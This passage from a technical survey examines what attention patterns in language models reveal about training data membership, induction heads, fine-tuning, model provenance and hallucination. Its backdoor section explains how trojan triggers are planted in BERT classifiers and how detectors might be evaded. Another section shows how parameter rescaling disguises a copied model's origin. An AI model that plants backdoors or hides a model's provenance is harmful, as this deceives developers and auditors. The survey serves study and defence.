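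It is also unclear how altering a text should affect attention. The paper first states that attention shifts more for members, because the alteration turns a memorised text into an unfamiliar one. A test with OPT-6.7B, in which the researchers dropped seven tokens, seems to support this. Elsewhere, the paper states that attention stays more stable for members, citing a plot for Pythia-1.4B on scientific papers. The two tests used different models, texts and measures, so both observations may be correct, but in that case there is no general rule about how members respond. The classifier learns whichever direction fits the labelled examples, so its accuracy supports neither explanation.

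The paper also reports that single heads separated GitHub members from non-members better than rival methods. It measures this separation by Hellinger distance, which is 0 if two distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. The best head reached 0.70, while the rival methods reached at most 0.56. This comparison favours attention, because the maximum over hundreds of heads would be fairly high even if each head's distance varied only by chance.

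### Solving WikiMIA without a model

WikiMIA contains excerpts from Wikipedia pages about events. Its members come from pages written before 2017 and its non-members from pages written after the start of 2023. The two sets therefore differ in much more than membership, a problem known as distribution shift.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) measured how well an attacker could identify training texts from this difference alone in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. Their attacks are blind, meaning that they never query a model. The simplest finds the dates in an excerpt and guesses that the excerpt was in the training data if the latest date is before 2023.

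| Method on WikiMIA | Consults the model | Members caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in the text | No | 52.3% |
| Word counts | No | 94.7% |
| Best published attack at the time | Yes | 43.2% |

Das and colleagues found the same weakness in all eight test sets they examined. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) reports that another word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.988 on WikiMIA's 32-token texts. AttenMIA averages 0.990 on these texts, so it does almost no better than counting words such as "2014" and "2023".

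A classifier can learn such differences from attention patterns. SparLeak could identify the illness in a query from a much rougher trace of attention, and distinguishing a text about 2014 from one about 2023 should be no harder.

This also makes the comparison with output-based methods unfair. AttenMIA learns from labelled examples, so it can adapt to the particular differences between WikiMIA's two sets, while a method that only ranks texts by loss can't. A fair comparison would include a blind classifier trained on the same labels, but Zaree and colleagues don't report one.

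The need for labels also limits how an attacker could use AttenMIA. AttenMIA assumes no access to the original training data, yet its classifier has to learn from texts known to be members. If a developer keeps its training data secret, an attacker has to guess which texts are members. The obvious way to guess is by date, which has the same problem as WikiMIA.

### Which version of MIMIR?

MIMIR should be a better test. Its members come from the Pile's training split and its non-members from the randomly chosen test split, so the two sets start out alike. However, Duan and colleagues also removed non-members that overlap heavily with the training data, using different filters for different versions. The mild filter removes a non-member if more than 80% of its 13-grams also occur in the training data, and a strict one does so if more than 20% of its 7-grams do.

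Strict filtering can remove the benefit of the random split. The overlap on GitHub is so large that only very unusual files fall below 20%, so a classifier can recognise non-members by their oddity. Meeus and colleagues confirmed this with a blind classifier based on word counts. It performed close to chance on texts taken directly from the Pile's two parts. It stayed there after mild filtering, except on GitHub, but did much better in most domains after strict filtering.

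Zaree and colleagues don't name the version they used, but their results for other methods suggest a strict filter. Their perplexity attack reached an AUROC of 0.87 on GitHub with a Pythia-6.9B trained on data with duplicates removed. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, but the loss attack of Duan and colleagues reached only 0.67 on the same model and domain. The gap is wider on DM Mathematics, a collection of mathematics problems (0.86 against 0.49), although one study used the ordinary model and the other used the one trained without duplicates.

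The paper's DM Mathematics test probably had only 89 members, whereas MIMIR normally provides 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members per domain. Nearly all the true-positive rates of the rival methods on this test are multiples of 1/89, such as 51.7% (46/89) and 34.8% (31/89). A strict filter would explain the small test, because the average non-member in DM Mathematics shares 72.8% of its 7-grams with the training data. Few non-members would pass the filter, and a balanced test would then use equally few members.

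The next table compares AttenMIA with the blind word counts of Meeus and colleagues. All figures are AUROCs.

| Domain | Word counts, mild filter | Word counts, strict filter | AttenMIA, Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0.68 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| DM Mathematics | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| PubMed Central | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| arXiv | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Wikipedia | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| General web pages | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

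AttenMIA does best in the domains where strict filtering makes the two sets easiest to tell apart without a model. The correlation between the last two columns is about 0.98. This is what one would expect if AttenMIA mainly detected unusual texts, but it isn't proof, because there are only six domains and the filter is unnamed.

AttenMIA scores higher than the word counts in every domain, so some of its success could still come from memorisation. But word counts are a crude blind method, and a better one might score as high as AttenMIA. Meeus and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound on what a blind classifier can achieve.

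### memTrace

memTrace combines attention with other internal values. For Pythia-1B it computes 2,085 features per text, and 705 of them (34%) come from attention. These include the entropy of each head's rows, their largest weights, how much attention goes to the previous token, and the average distance between a token and what it attends to. Another 650 features describe how confident the model's predictions are at each layer, and 431 describe how much the hidden states change from one layer to the next. The rest cover matters such as the sparsity of the hidden states. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote, learns to separate labelled members from non-members.

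Makhija and colleagues state that they used the mild version of MIMIR, which makes their results harder to dismiss. The table shows AUROCs for Pythia-1B next to the word counts of Meeus and colleagues. In the WikiMIA row, the word counts are based on the 32-token texts.

| Test set | Perplexity | memTrace | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIR, Wikipedia | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| MIMIR, PubMed Central | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
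| MIMIR, Hacker News | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| MIMIR, GitHub | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| WikiMIA | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

On WikiMIA, memTrace does worse than counting words. But on Wikipedia texts from MIMIR it reaches 0.89, while perplexity and word counts are both close to chance, so an obvious difference in vocabulary can't explain the result.

It is also unclear how much attention contributes. Some heads had lower entropy and larger maximum weights on texts from the training data, as the hypothesis predicts, but Makhija and colleagues don't report a score for the attention features alone. When they ranked the groups of features by importance, attention came first on GitHub and second elsewhere, behind the confidence of the predictions. But correlated features can substitute for one another in a random forest, so a high rank doesn't show that the classifier would do worse without attention.

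Overlap affects memTrace's results too. Makhija and colleagues compared the mild filter with one that allows at most 20% of 13-grams to overlap:

| Domain and model | Up to 80% overlap | Up to 20% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, Pythia-70M | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| GitHub, Pythia-1B | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| GitHub, Pythia-6.9B | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| DM Mathematics, Pythia-1B | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| DM Mathematics, Pythia-6.9B | 0.74 | 0.77 |

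They conclude that overlap makes membership harder to detect because the model has already seen parts of the non-members. This is reasonable, since a file of mostly familiar code is hardly new to the model. But the word counts show that the stricter filter also leaves non-members that are more unusual, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The gain is largest for Pythia-70M on GitHub, although such a small model should have memorised the least.

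### The missing control

To control for differences between the texts other than membership, researchers could compute the same features with a second model that was trained on neither set, then train a new classifier on those features.

| What the features reflect | Model that saw only the members | Model that saw neither set |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | High AUROC | About 0.5 |
| Other differences between the texts | High AUROC | High AUROC |

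A model that saw both sets would work equally well as a control, since both would be equally familiar. Neither paper reports such a control, but memTrace's results for LLaMA-7B come close to one. MIMIR's labels are based on whether a text is in the training or test part of the Pile. These labels are correct for Pythia, but Meta trained LLaMA on its own mix of public data. The Pile was split at random, so whether a Wikipedia article landed in the training or test part should have no bearing on whether LLaMA saw it, and the AUROC should be about 0.5.

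| Domain in MIMIR | memTrace, Pythia-6.9B | memTrace, LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| PubMed Central | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Hacker News | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| GitHub | 0.77 | 0.78 |

In three of the four domains, LLaMA has the highest score of the seven models that Makhija and colleagues tested. They interpret the agreement between models as a sign that all language models are vulnerable to membership inference. A more likely explanation is that the classifier detects something about the texts, or about how the researchers processed them. Their interpretation would require LLaMA's data to have contained the Pile's training part but not its test part, which is hard to believe for Wikipedia, where both sets of articles were equally public.

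It is unclear what the classifier detects instead. The word counts ignore word order, layout and any word that appears in fewer than 5% of the texts, so they could easily fail to show a difference between members and non-members. The classifier could also be detecting text length. A row with 200 tokens can spread its attention more widely than a row with 100, so entropy and average distance both vary with length. If members and non-members differed slightly in length, hundreds of attention features would reflect it.

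Other results also fit this explanation. Larger models memorise more, and Duan and colleagues found that output-based attacks generally work better on them. But memTrace's score on Hacker News only rises from 0.82 with 70 million parameters to 0.83 with 6.9 billion. Removing duplicates from the training data should reduce memorisation, and Duan and colleagues found that it weakened the attacks they tested, yet it barely changed AttenMIA's scores on GitHub and Hacker News. Zaree and colleagues conclude that removing duplicates is a poor defence, but if the attack recognises unusual texts rather than memorised ones, its scores could stay the same even if memorisation fell.

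### Evidence that doesn't depend on the labels

Zaree and colleagues also ran an experiment without labelled test sets. They took 14,000 short openings from web pages, had GPT-2 continue each one, and measured how closely its text matched the page's real continuation. A close match suggests that the model is reproducing text from its training data. Among the 1,000 best and 1,000 worst matches, AttenMIA's score had a correlation of 0.48 with the quality of the match, compared with 0.32 for the best rival score.

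This is better evidence that attention is related to memorisation, though leaving out the 12,000 cases in the middle probably makes the correlation look stronger than it is. The paper's two examples are an alphabetical list of countries and boilerplate from a website. Both occur on many pages and are easy to continue, so the score may respond to repetitive or predictable text. Like Stoehr and colleagues' work on recited passages, the finding concerns text that a model can reproduce, not the far larger number of texts it saw once and can't recite.

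Makhija and colleagues tested their classifier on lightly edited texts, in which another model had replaced about 15% of the words. With Pythia-1B, it recognised only 14.6% of the edited Wikipedia members. This could mean that the classifier detects memory of the exact wording, since such edits should have made less difference if it relied on the topic or the date. But the edits also make a text less natural, which could change the model's confidence and attention even if it had never seen the original.

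### What a convincing test would need

Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks only on models with a random split between training and test texts, such as those trained on the Pile or on DataComp-LM, a more recent collection. If researchers filter a test set afterwards, any attack should beat a strong blind classifier. Meeus and colleagues also discuss inserting unique random sequences into the training data. Researchers can generate all the sequences in the same way and choose at random which to insert, so members and non-members do not differ systematically and hardly overlap with other texts.

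Pythia's developers published versions of the model saved at intermediate stages of training, so researchers could also run the same text through the versions from just before and just after the model was trained on it. They would have to compare any change in attention patterns with the change for texts not used in training between those versions, since attention shifts as the model improves in general. This design compares each text with itself, so differences in date, topic or length could not be mistaken for evidence that a text was in the training data.

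## What do attention patterns show about how a model was trained?

Membership inference is about single texts, but attention patterns might also show broader facts about a model's training, such as when its abilities developed, whether an attacker planted a hidden trigger in it, or whether a company built it from another company's model. Researchers study how abilities develop by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved throughout training.

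### When induction heads appear

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which is 1% to 2% of the way through for a large model. In-context learning improved sharply in the same window. Before it, the loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th, and afterwards it was about 0.4 nats lower. Nats measure loss computed with natural logarithms, so a gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about $e^{0.4}$, or 1.5, times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. The gap stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training and was similar for models of different sizes.

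The model's predictions changed as one would expect from heads that copy whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the end of the repeated name "Dursleys" became much easier to predict. "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Induction heads and in-context learning may appear at the same time because models are learning to combine heads across layers in general, which would make other mechanisms possible too. Olsson and colleagues raise this possibility, and they had only 15 checkpoints for their large models. Their stronger evidence is an experiment in which mixing neighbouring tokens' keys made in-context learning appear earlier in models with two or more layers.

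Singh, Moskovitz and Hill (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained models on synthetic data while holding selected internal values fixed. They identified three smaller circuits that interact to produce an induction head. The sudden change may therefore occur when the last of these circuits forms.

### What brings induction heads about

The timing depends heavily on how much text a model processes before each update of its parameters. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models with different settings and also examined existing models with up to 7 billion parameters. If each update uses $B$ passages of $C$ tokens, induction heads begin to form after about

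$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

training tokens. The formula's values had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed ones, and model size made no significant difference. Two sets of values show how much the settings matter:

| Passages per update | Tokens per passage | Updates until induction heads form | Training tokens until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

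With larger batches, induction heads form in fewer training steps but after more text. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore probably depends on their training settings.

Whether induction heads form depends on repetition in the training data. On ordinary web text, none formed when passages had 16 tokens or fewer, or when only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. Aoyama and colleagues then generated text in which they controlled how often a token "A" recurs after an earlier pair "A B" (frequency) and how often "B" then follows it again (reliability). Induction heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability was 0.9, but not when the two values were swapped, although 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases. When reliability is low, copying the token that followed "A" earlier is of little use because a different token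 usually comes next.

When each token was independent of the one before it, repetition alone did not produce induction heads by the standard attention test, even with both quantities at 0.9. Other measures did show some similar behaviour.

Longer passages can also delay induction heads. Muşat and colleagues found that the time one takes to emerge grows with the square of the text's length. They used a minimal task designed to require in-context learning, where a longer text presumably makes the right token harder to find. In ordinary language, a longer passage also contains more repeated pairs and gives the model more tokens per update. Aoyama and colleagues use these opposing effects to explain a similar conflict with another study, and the same explanation probably applies here.

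Finding induction heads in a finished model therefore reveals little about its particular training data, because ordinary text easily meets the conditions for them to form. It also doesn't reveal when they formed. The first public checkpoint of the open model OLMo comes after 4 billion tokens, which Aoyama and colleagues think is probably too late to observe them forming.

### Attention to grammar in BERT

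Heads that follow grammatical relations also appear suddenly. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT from three random starting points. At regular intervals, they took the best head for each grammatical relation and measured the share of links between words that it identified correctly. This share jumped after about 20,000 training steps and then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, rose sharply soon afterwards.

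To test whether the first change caused the second, they added a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(i,j).$$

The sum covers all pairs of grammatically connected words, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the highest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ discourages this attention and a negative one encourages it. The table shows results after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of language tasks on which the researchers trained each model further.

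| Attention between grammatically connected words | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Discouraging attention between related words lowered BLiMP accuracy, and the sudden rise no longer occurred. This is better evidence than ablating heads in a finished model, which can't show whether the model needed them in order to learn. But the penalty restricts the flow of information between related words in every head, so the result shows that this attention matters for grammar, but not that it requires specialised heads. The model still scored 0.67 on BLiMP, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it handled some of the grammar in other ways.

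Encouraging attention to follow grammar made the loss much worse and didn't improve BLiMP scores. Across the three ordinary models, how closely attention followed grammar also didn't correlate with performance. A BERT model whose attention resembles a textbook analysis is therefore not necessarily better at grammar.

Chen and colleagues penalized models for attending to grammar, and the timing of the penalty affected the final attention patterns. During the penalty, the models improved abruptly in some other way after about 6,000 steps. If the penalty continued past that point, the usual jump in attention to grammar never came, even after they removed the penalty. Ending it earlier made the jump larger, although the gains in performance were no longer significant after longer training. Two models trained on the same texts can therefore have different attention patterns.

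### What fine-tuning changes

Most models go through further training before their developers release them. They learn from examples of requests and good responses in instruction tuning, and from scores for their own outputs in reinforcement learning. This training usually doesn't change the number or order of the attention heads, so researchers can give a base model and its tuned version the same text and compare their attention patterns head by head.

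To identify where a model came from, *AttnDiff* (2026) compares how models' attention changes when one word in a prompt is replaced with a word that contradicts the rest. For each head, it subtracts the original attention pattern from the new one. If a row changes from 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the difference is 0, −0.4 and 0.4. The method then summarises these differences, for example by how concentrated they are and how far they reach.

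In a plot of these summaries, models with the same origin cluster together, apart from models from other sources. Fine-tuning evidently preserves enough of a base model's attention behaviour to identify its family. Two versions of a model can still differ considerably while being closer to each other than to a model from another company. Models in a family also tend to share a tokenizer and a layout of heads, which may account for part of the clustering.

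Fine-tuning hardly affects a much cruder measure, the spread of the parameters in each attention matrix around their average. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) found virtually identical results for Llama-3.1-70B and a version that Nvidia had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Two versions of Qwen2.5-7B tuned for reasoning also matched their base model closely.

We can infer little about attention patterns from these results. Shuffling the entries of a query matrix wouldn't change their spread, but it would destroy what the heads had learned to attend to. Further training can also change attention drastically if the objective rewards it, as Pruthi and colleagues showed by manipulating BERT.

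### Attention that fixes on a trigger

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a model. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a particular word, to some of the training texts and gives those texts a wrong label. The model then behaves normally unless the trigger appears. One trojaned classifier labelled a review that began "Brilliant over-acting by Lesley Ann Warren" positive, but labelled it negative when the word "Entirely" was added at the start.

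In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned 1,375 BERT classifiers on four sets of reviews and put a backdoor in about half of the classifiers. The triggers were single characters, words or short phrases, and they worked on at least 96.8% of texts. On ordinary reviews, the backdoored models' accuracy was within one percentage point of the clean models' accuracy.

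The researchers looked for heads in which many tokens, often at least 60%, give their largest weight to the same token. They then inserted the trigger and checked whether these heads switched to it. The table shows the share of trojaned models and of clean models with heads that switched.

| What the head normally attends to | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words of praise or criticism | 79% / 10% | 74% / 16% | 82% / 5% | 81% / 8% |
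| Separators and punctuation | 86% / 1% | 80% / 1% | 93% / 1% | 89% / 0% |
| Other words | 81% / 18% | 81% / 28% | 89% / 12% | 91% / 28% |

The difference is clearest for heads that normally attend to separators. In the IMDB models, these heads gave the trigger an average weight of 0.67 if the model had the backdoor and almost 0 if it didn't. Separators are often attention sinks, so backdoor training may repurpose heads that would otherwise do little on these texts.

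Lyu and colleagues regard the switching heads as the main cause of the backdoor's effect, but their ablation supports a weaker claim. Removing all these heads raised accuracy on reviews with a trigger by 22 to 32 percentage points. On IMDB, accuracy rose from about 3% to 34%, so roughly two thirds of the reviews still had the wrong label. A model so damaged that it only guessed between the two labels would reach 50%, so some of the improvement may come from general damage to the model rather than a weaker backdoor. Removing the same number of other heads would help separate these explanations.

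Their detector, AttenTD, works even when the trigger is unknown. It inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into a fixed set of reviews and keeps the words that change the model's label for 90% of the reviews. It also combines the most suspicious words into phrases. If heads shift their attention to any candidate word or phrase, the detector classifies the model as trojaned.

| | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
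|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttenTD, accuracy | 97% | 95% | 94% | 97% |
| Best of four other detectors | 69% | 67% | 68% | 73% |

These rates probably overstate how well the detector would do against a real attacker. The researchers drew their word and phrase triggers from a list of neutral words that appears to come from the same lexicon as the detector's candidates, so the search was likely to include the right words. It is also unclear how much attention adds. In a clean model, few neutral words should change nine labels out of ten, so the search may identify most backdoors without using attention. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method might evade it. The attacker could, for example, penalise attention to the trigger during training, as Pruthi and colleagues did with other words.

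### Backdoors beyond BERT

*Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (2024) reports similar results, again for sentiment classifiers. It found heads dominated by the trigger in about 94% of 95 trojaned models and in none of 94 clean ones. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents the BERT analysis again, with the same example of "brilliant" and "entirely". These results don't show whether backdoors in current text-generating models affect attention in the same way.

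The test would need changes before it could be used on such a model. In a left-to-right model, only the trigger and later tokens can attend to the trigger. If the trigger is the 80th of 100 tokens, at most 21% of the tokens can give it their largest weight, far below a threshold of 60%. Attention sinks could also keep a trigger from receiving the largest weight, even if it mattered a great deal. If the trigger is a topic or a writing style, there may be no single token to find.

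### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

Some researchers try to determine a model's origin from the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and from the output matrix that combines the heads. These matrices are learned parameters, not attention patterns, so researchers can examine them without running the model on a text.

Yoon and colleagues, of the group HonestAGI, used this approach to accuse Huawei of copying. They computed the standard deviation of the entries in each layer's query matrix, which gives one number per layer, and did the same for the other three types of matrix. They then correlated these sequences of numbers between models. The correlation is 1 even if one model's numbers are twice the other's in every layer.

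Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each token passes through only some of its feed-forward parts. Its correlations with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B were:

| Query | Key | Value | Output | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.867 | 0.928 | 0.939 | 0.973 | 0.927 |

Most other pairs of the twelve models compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning that it had copied the finished model's parameters into a mixture-of-experts model and trained that model further. In Qwen1.5-MoE, a documented case of upcycling, the sequences had stayed similar to those of the original model. The feed-forward matrices of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also had similar standard deviations.

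HonestAGI posted the accusation on 4 July 2025, and Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied it the next day. The lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The Decoder reported that Huawei claimed to have trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. It also reported that the accusation had since disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy remained.

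The accusers also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code, according to zhangxinyue (2025) in the business publication TMTPost. This suggests that Huawei reused code, which is different from reusing trained parameters. Huawei said the team had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, as reported in Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*.

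The similarity between the two models needs explaining, but the method's error rate is unknown. Twelve models form 66 pairs, but several models come from the same developer, which leaves too few independent comparisons to show how often unrelated models reach a correlation of 0.927. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9. Standard deviations may also follow smooth trends from early to late layers, and two sequences that both rise with depth can correlate strongly without a common origin. The four types of matrix don't provide independent evidence either, because they come from the same layers and training run.

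Since both models are open, comparing individual parameters would be a stronger test. Matching entries should be almost uncorrelated if the two models started from different random numbers, but a copy should stay somewhat correlated with the original even after long training. The matrices would need to be the same size, with their rows and columns in the same order.

### Fingerprints that survive disguise

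Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rewrite its parameters without changing its behaviour. Multiplying a layer's query matrix by 3 and dividing its key matrix by 3 leaves every attention score the same. Yoon and colleagues describe their fingerprint as robust to rescaling, but this is only true if the factor is the same in every layer. The following example uses different factors:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
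|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the query matrix | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Factor for queries (keys are divided by it) | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| New standard deviation | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The old and new sequences have a correlation of −0.96, although the two models give identical answers to every prompt.

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes several methods that instead use quantities such changes can't affect. One later example is *SELF* (2025). It considers an adversary who replaces the query and key matrices with

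$$\hat W_Q = P\,W_Q\,C, \qquad \hat W_K = P\,W_K\,C^{-\top},$$

where $P$ reorders the entries of the hidden state and $C$ is any invertible matrix. In the product of the two, $C$ cancels:

$$\hat W_Q \hat W_K^{\top} = P\,W_Q\,C\,C^{-1}\,W_K^{\top} P^{\top} = P\,\bigl(W_Q W_K^{\top}\bigr)\,P^{\top}.$$

Reordering a matrix's rows and columns in the same way doesn't change its eigenvalues or singular values, which describe how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. *SELF* builds its fingerprint from these values for every layer, so this reordering can't change the fingerprint. That doesn't show how often independently trained models would have similar fingerprints. Such false matches are the error that matters most when one company accuses another of copying.

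This kind of rewriting leaves every attention weight unchanged, so a fingerprint based on attention patterns, such as that of *AttnDiff*, survives it too. But the investigator has to run both models on the same prompts.

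## Can attention patterns show that a model is making things up?

Language models sometimes write fluent statements that are false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucination. The term covers both statements that a document in the prompt doesn't support, known as contextual hallucinations, and facts that a model gets wrong from memory when it has no document.

One news article says that US national parks will waive their fees on a Saturday and Sunday during a week that runs from 18 to 26 April. A model's summary of the article lists free admission on both weekends, 18–19 and 25–26 April. This error is a contextual hallucination because the summary contradicts the text the model was given. If the model had instead got the National Park Service's founding year wrong from its training data, attention to a document could not have caused the error.

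Attention should reveal more about contextual errors than about errors in remembered facts. A document's content reaches the answer only through attention, so an answer can hardly depend on a document that no head attends to. A remembered fact comes from the model's parameters, while attention patterns cover only the tokens in the context. The experiments on retrieval heads fit this, because masking those heads did little harm to answers that the model gave from its own knowledge.

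But attention to the document doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Both 18 and 26 April appear in the article about the parks, so the model probably attended to the right passage but combined the dates wrongly. Errors of memory may also affect attention indirectly, for example if nothing in the question is useful to some heads and they attend to an attention sink instead.

### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, proposed a simple measure of how much a model attends to its prompt as opposed to its own answer. Suppose a head puts a total weight of $c$ on the $N$ tokens of the context and $g$ on the $m$ tokens that the model has written so far. The lookback ratio compares the average weights per token:

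$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{c/N}{c/N + g/m}.$$

If 100 context tokens receive 0.8 of the weight and 10 new tokens receive 0.2, the average weights per token are 0.008 and 0.02, so the ratio is $0.008/0.028$, or 0.29. Once the model has written 50 tokens, the same split gives a ratio of 0.67. The ratio therefore depends on the position in the answer as well as on the head's behaviour. It would also be the same if the entire 0.8 fell on an attention sink at the start of the context, even though the head would then take almost nothing from the document.

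Chuang and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions using supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the hallucinated passages and found 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct. The researchers averaged each head's ratio over a passage and trained a logistic regression, a weighted sum, on the 1,024 averages. They compared it with a probe trained on hidden states from the 28th layer.

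The table shows AUROCs for two versions of the task. In the easier one, the detector receives passages that are entirely hallucinated or entirely sound. In the more realistic one, it receives chunks of eight tokens and must identify those that contain any hallucinated text.

| Trained on → tested on | Marked passages: lookback | Marked passages: hidden states | Chunks: lookback | Chunks: hidden states |
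|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers → answers | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Answers → summaries | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Summaries → summaries | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Summaries → answers | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The two detectors do about equally well on marked passages. On chunks, the hidden-state detector is clearly better when tested on the same task it was trained on. The lookback-ratio detector does better on a new task, but its AUROC of 0.66 is still poor.

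For some heads, the classifier treats more attention to the model's own output, rather than to the document, as a sign of truth. Chuang and colleagues suspect that these heads keep the answer consistent with itself. A detector for summaries scored 0.85 with all the heads, 0.75 with only the 100 heads that had the most positive coefficients, and 0.74 with only the 100 that had the most negative.

### Attention entropy

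Entropy measures how widely a row spreads its weight, and some detectors use it as a sign of error. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) treats high entropy as a sign that the model has no clear evidence. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, assume nearly the opposite, that attention is balanced in sound text and biased towards certain tokens when a model hallucinates.

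They divide the entropy of row $i$ by its largest possible value, so that long and short rows are comparable:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{-\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \log a_{ij}}{\log i}.$$

For weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, $\gamma$ is $1.36/2$, or 0.68. Two other features measure how much attention a token receives from later tokens and how evenly that attention is spread across them. A small transformer takes these features for all heads as input and labels each token as hallucinated or not.

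Ogasa and Arase used RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 responses from six models with the hallucinated stretches marked. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for detecting individual hallucinated tokens. F1 is high only if a detector finds most hallucinated tokens and raises few false alarms.

| Detector | Answers to questions | Descriptions of data | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention features | 56.3 | 55.3 | 42.7 |
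| The same, weighted by vector length | 55.6 | 55.2 | 44.5 |
| Language model fine-tuned to mark errors | 59.7 | 50.4 | 41.6 |
| Lookback ratio, chunks of eight tokens | 20.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

In answers to questions, the attention detector found 69% of the hallucinated tokens, but fewer than half of the tokens it flagged were hallucinated. Weighting attention by the length of the value vectors made little difference. In summaries with the smallest share of hallucinated tokens, the attention features and the fine-tuned model both scored zero.

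The lookback detector scored low because hallucinated tokens are rare and the classifier labelled almost everything as not hallucinated. This is consistent with the earlier AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold.

Ogasa and Arase took attention weights from Llama-3-8B as it read responses it had not written. Its attention patterns differed when the text was unsupported, which is useful for checking closed models. However, the result can't show what happens inside a model while it makes something up.

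### Attention as a graph

An attention pattern can also describe a graph, with tokens as points and attention weights as the strengths of the links between them. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, suspected that hallucinations arise when something obstructs the flow of information through this graph. Their detection method, LapEigvals, uses the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix often used to study bottlenecks in networks.

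In this case the eigenvalues are easy to compute. The Laplacian of a left-to-right attention pattern is triangular, so its eigenvalues are the entries on its diagonal. For token $i$ in a text of $T$ tokens, the eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T} a_{ui} \;-\; a_{ii},$$

which is the average weight the token receives from itself and later tokens, minus the weight it gives itself. For a text with three tokens:

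| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in row 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Weights in row 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| Weights in row 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average weight received | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Eigenvalue | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0 |

The method sorts each head's eigenvalues, which discards the order of the tokens, and keeps up to 100 of the largest. It then compresses the results for all heads and trains a logistic regression on them.

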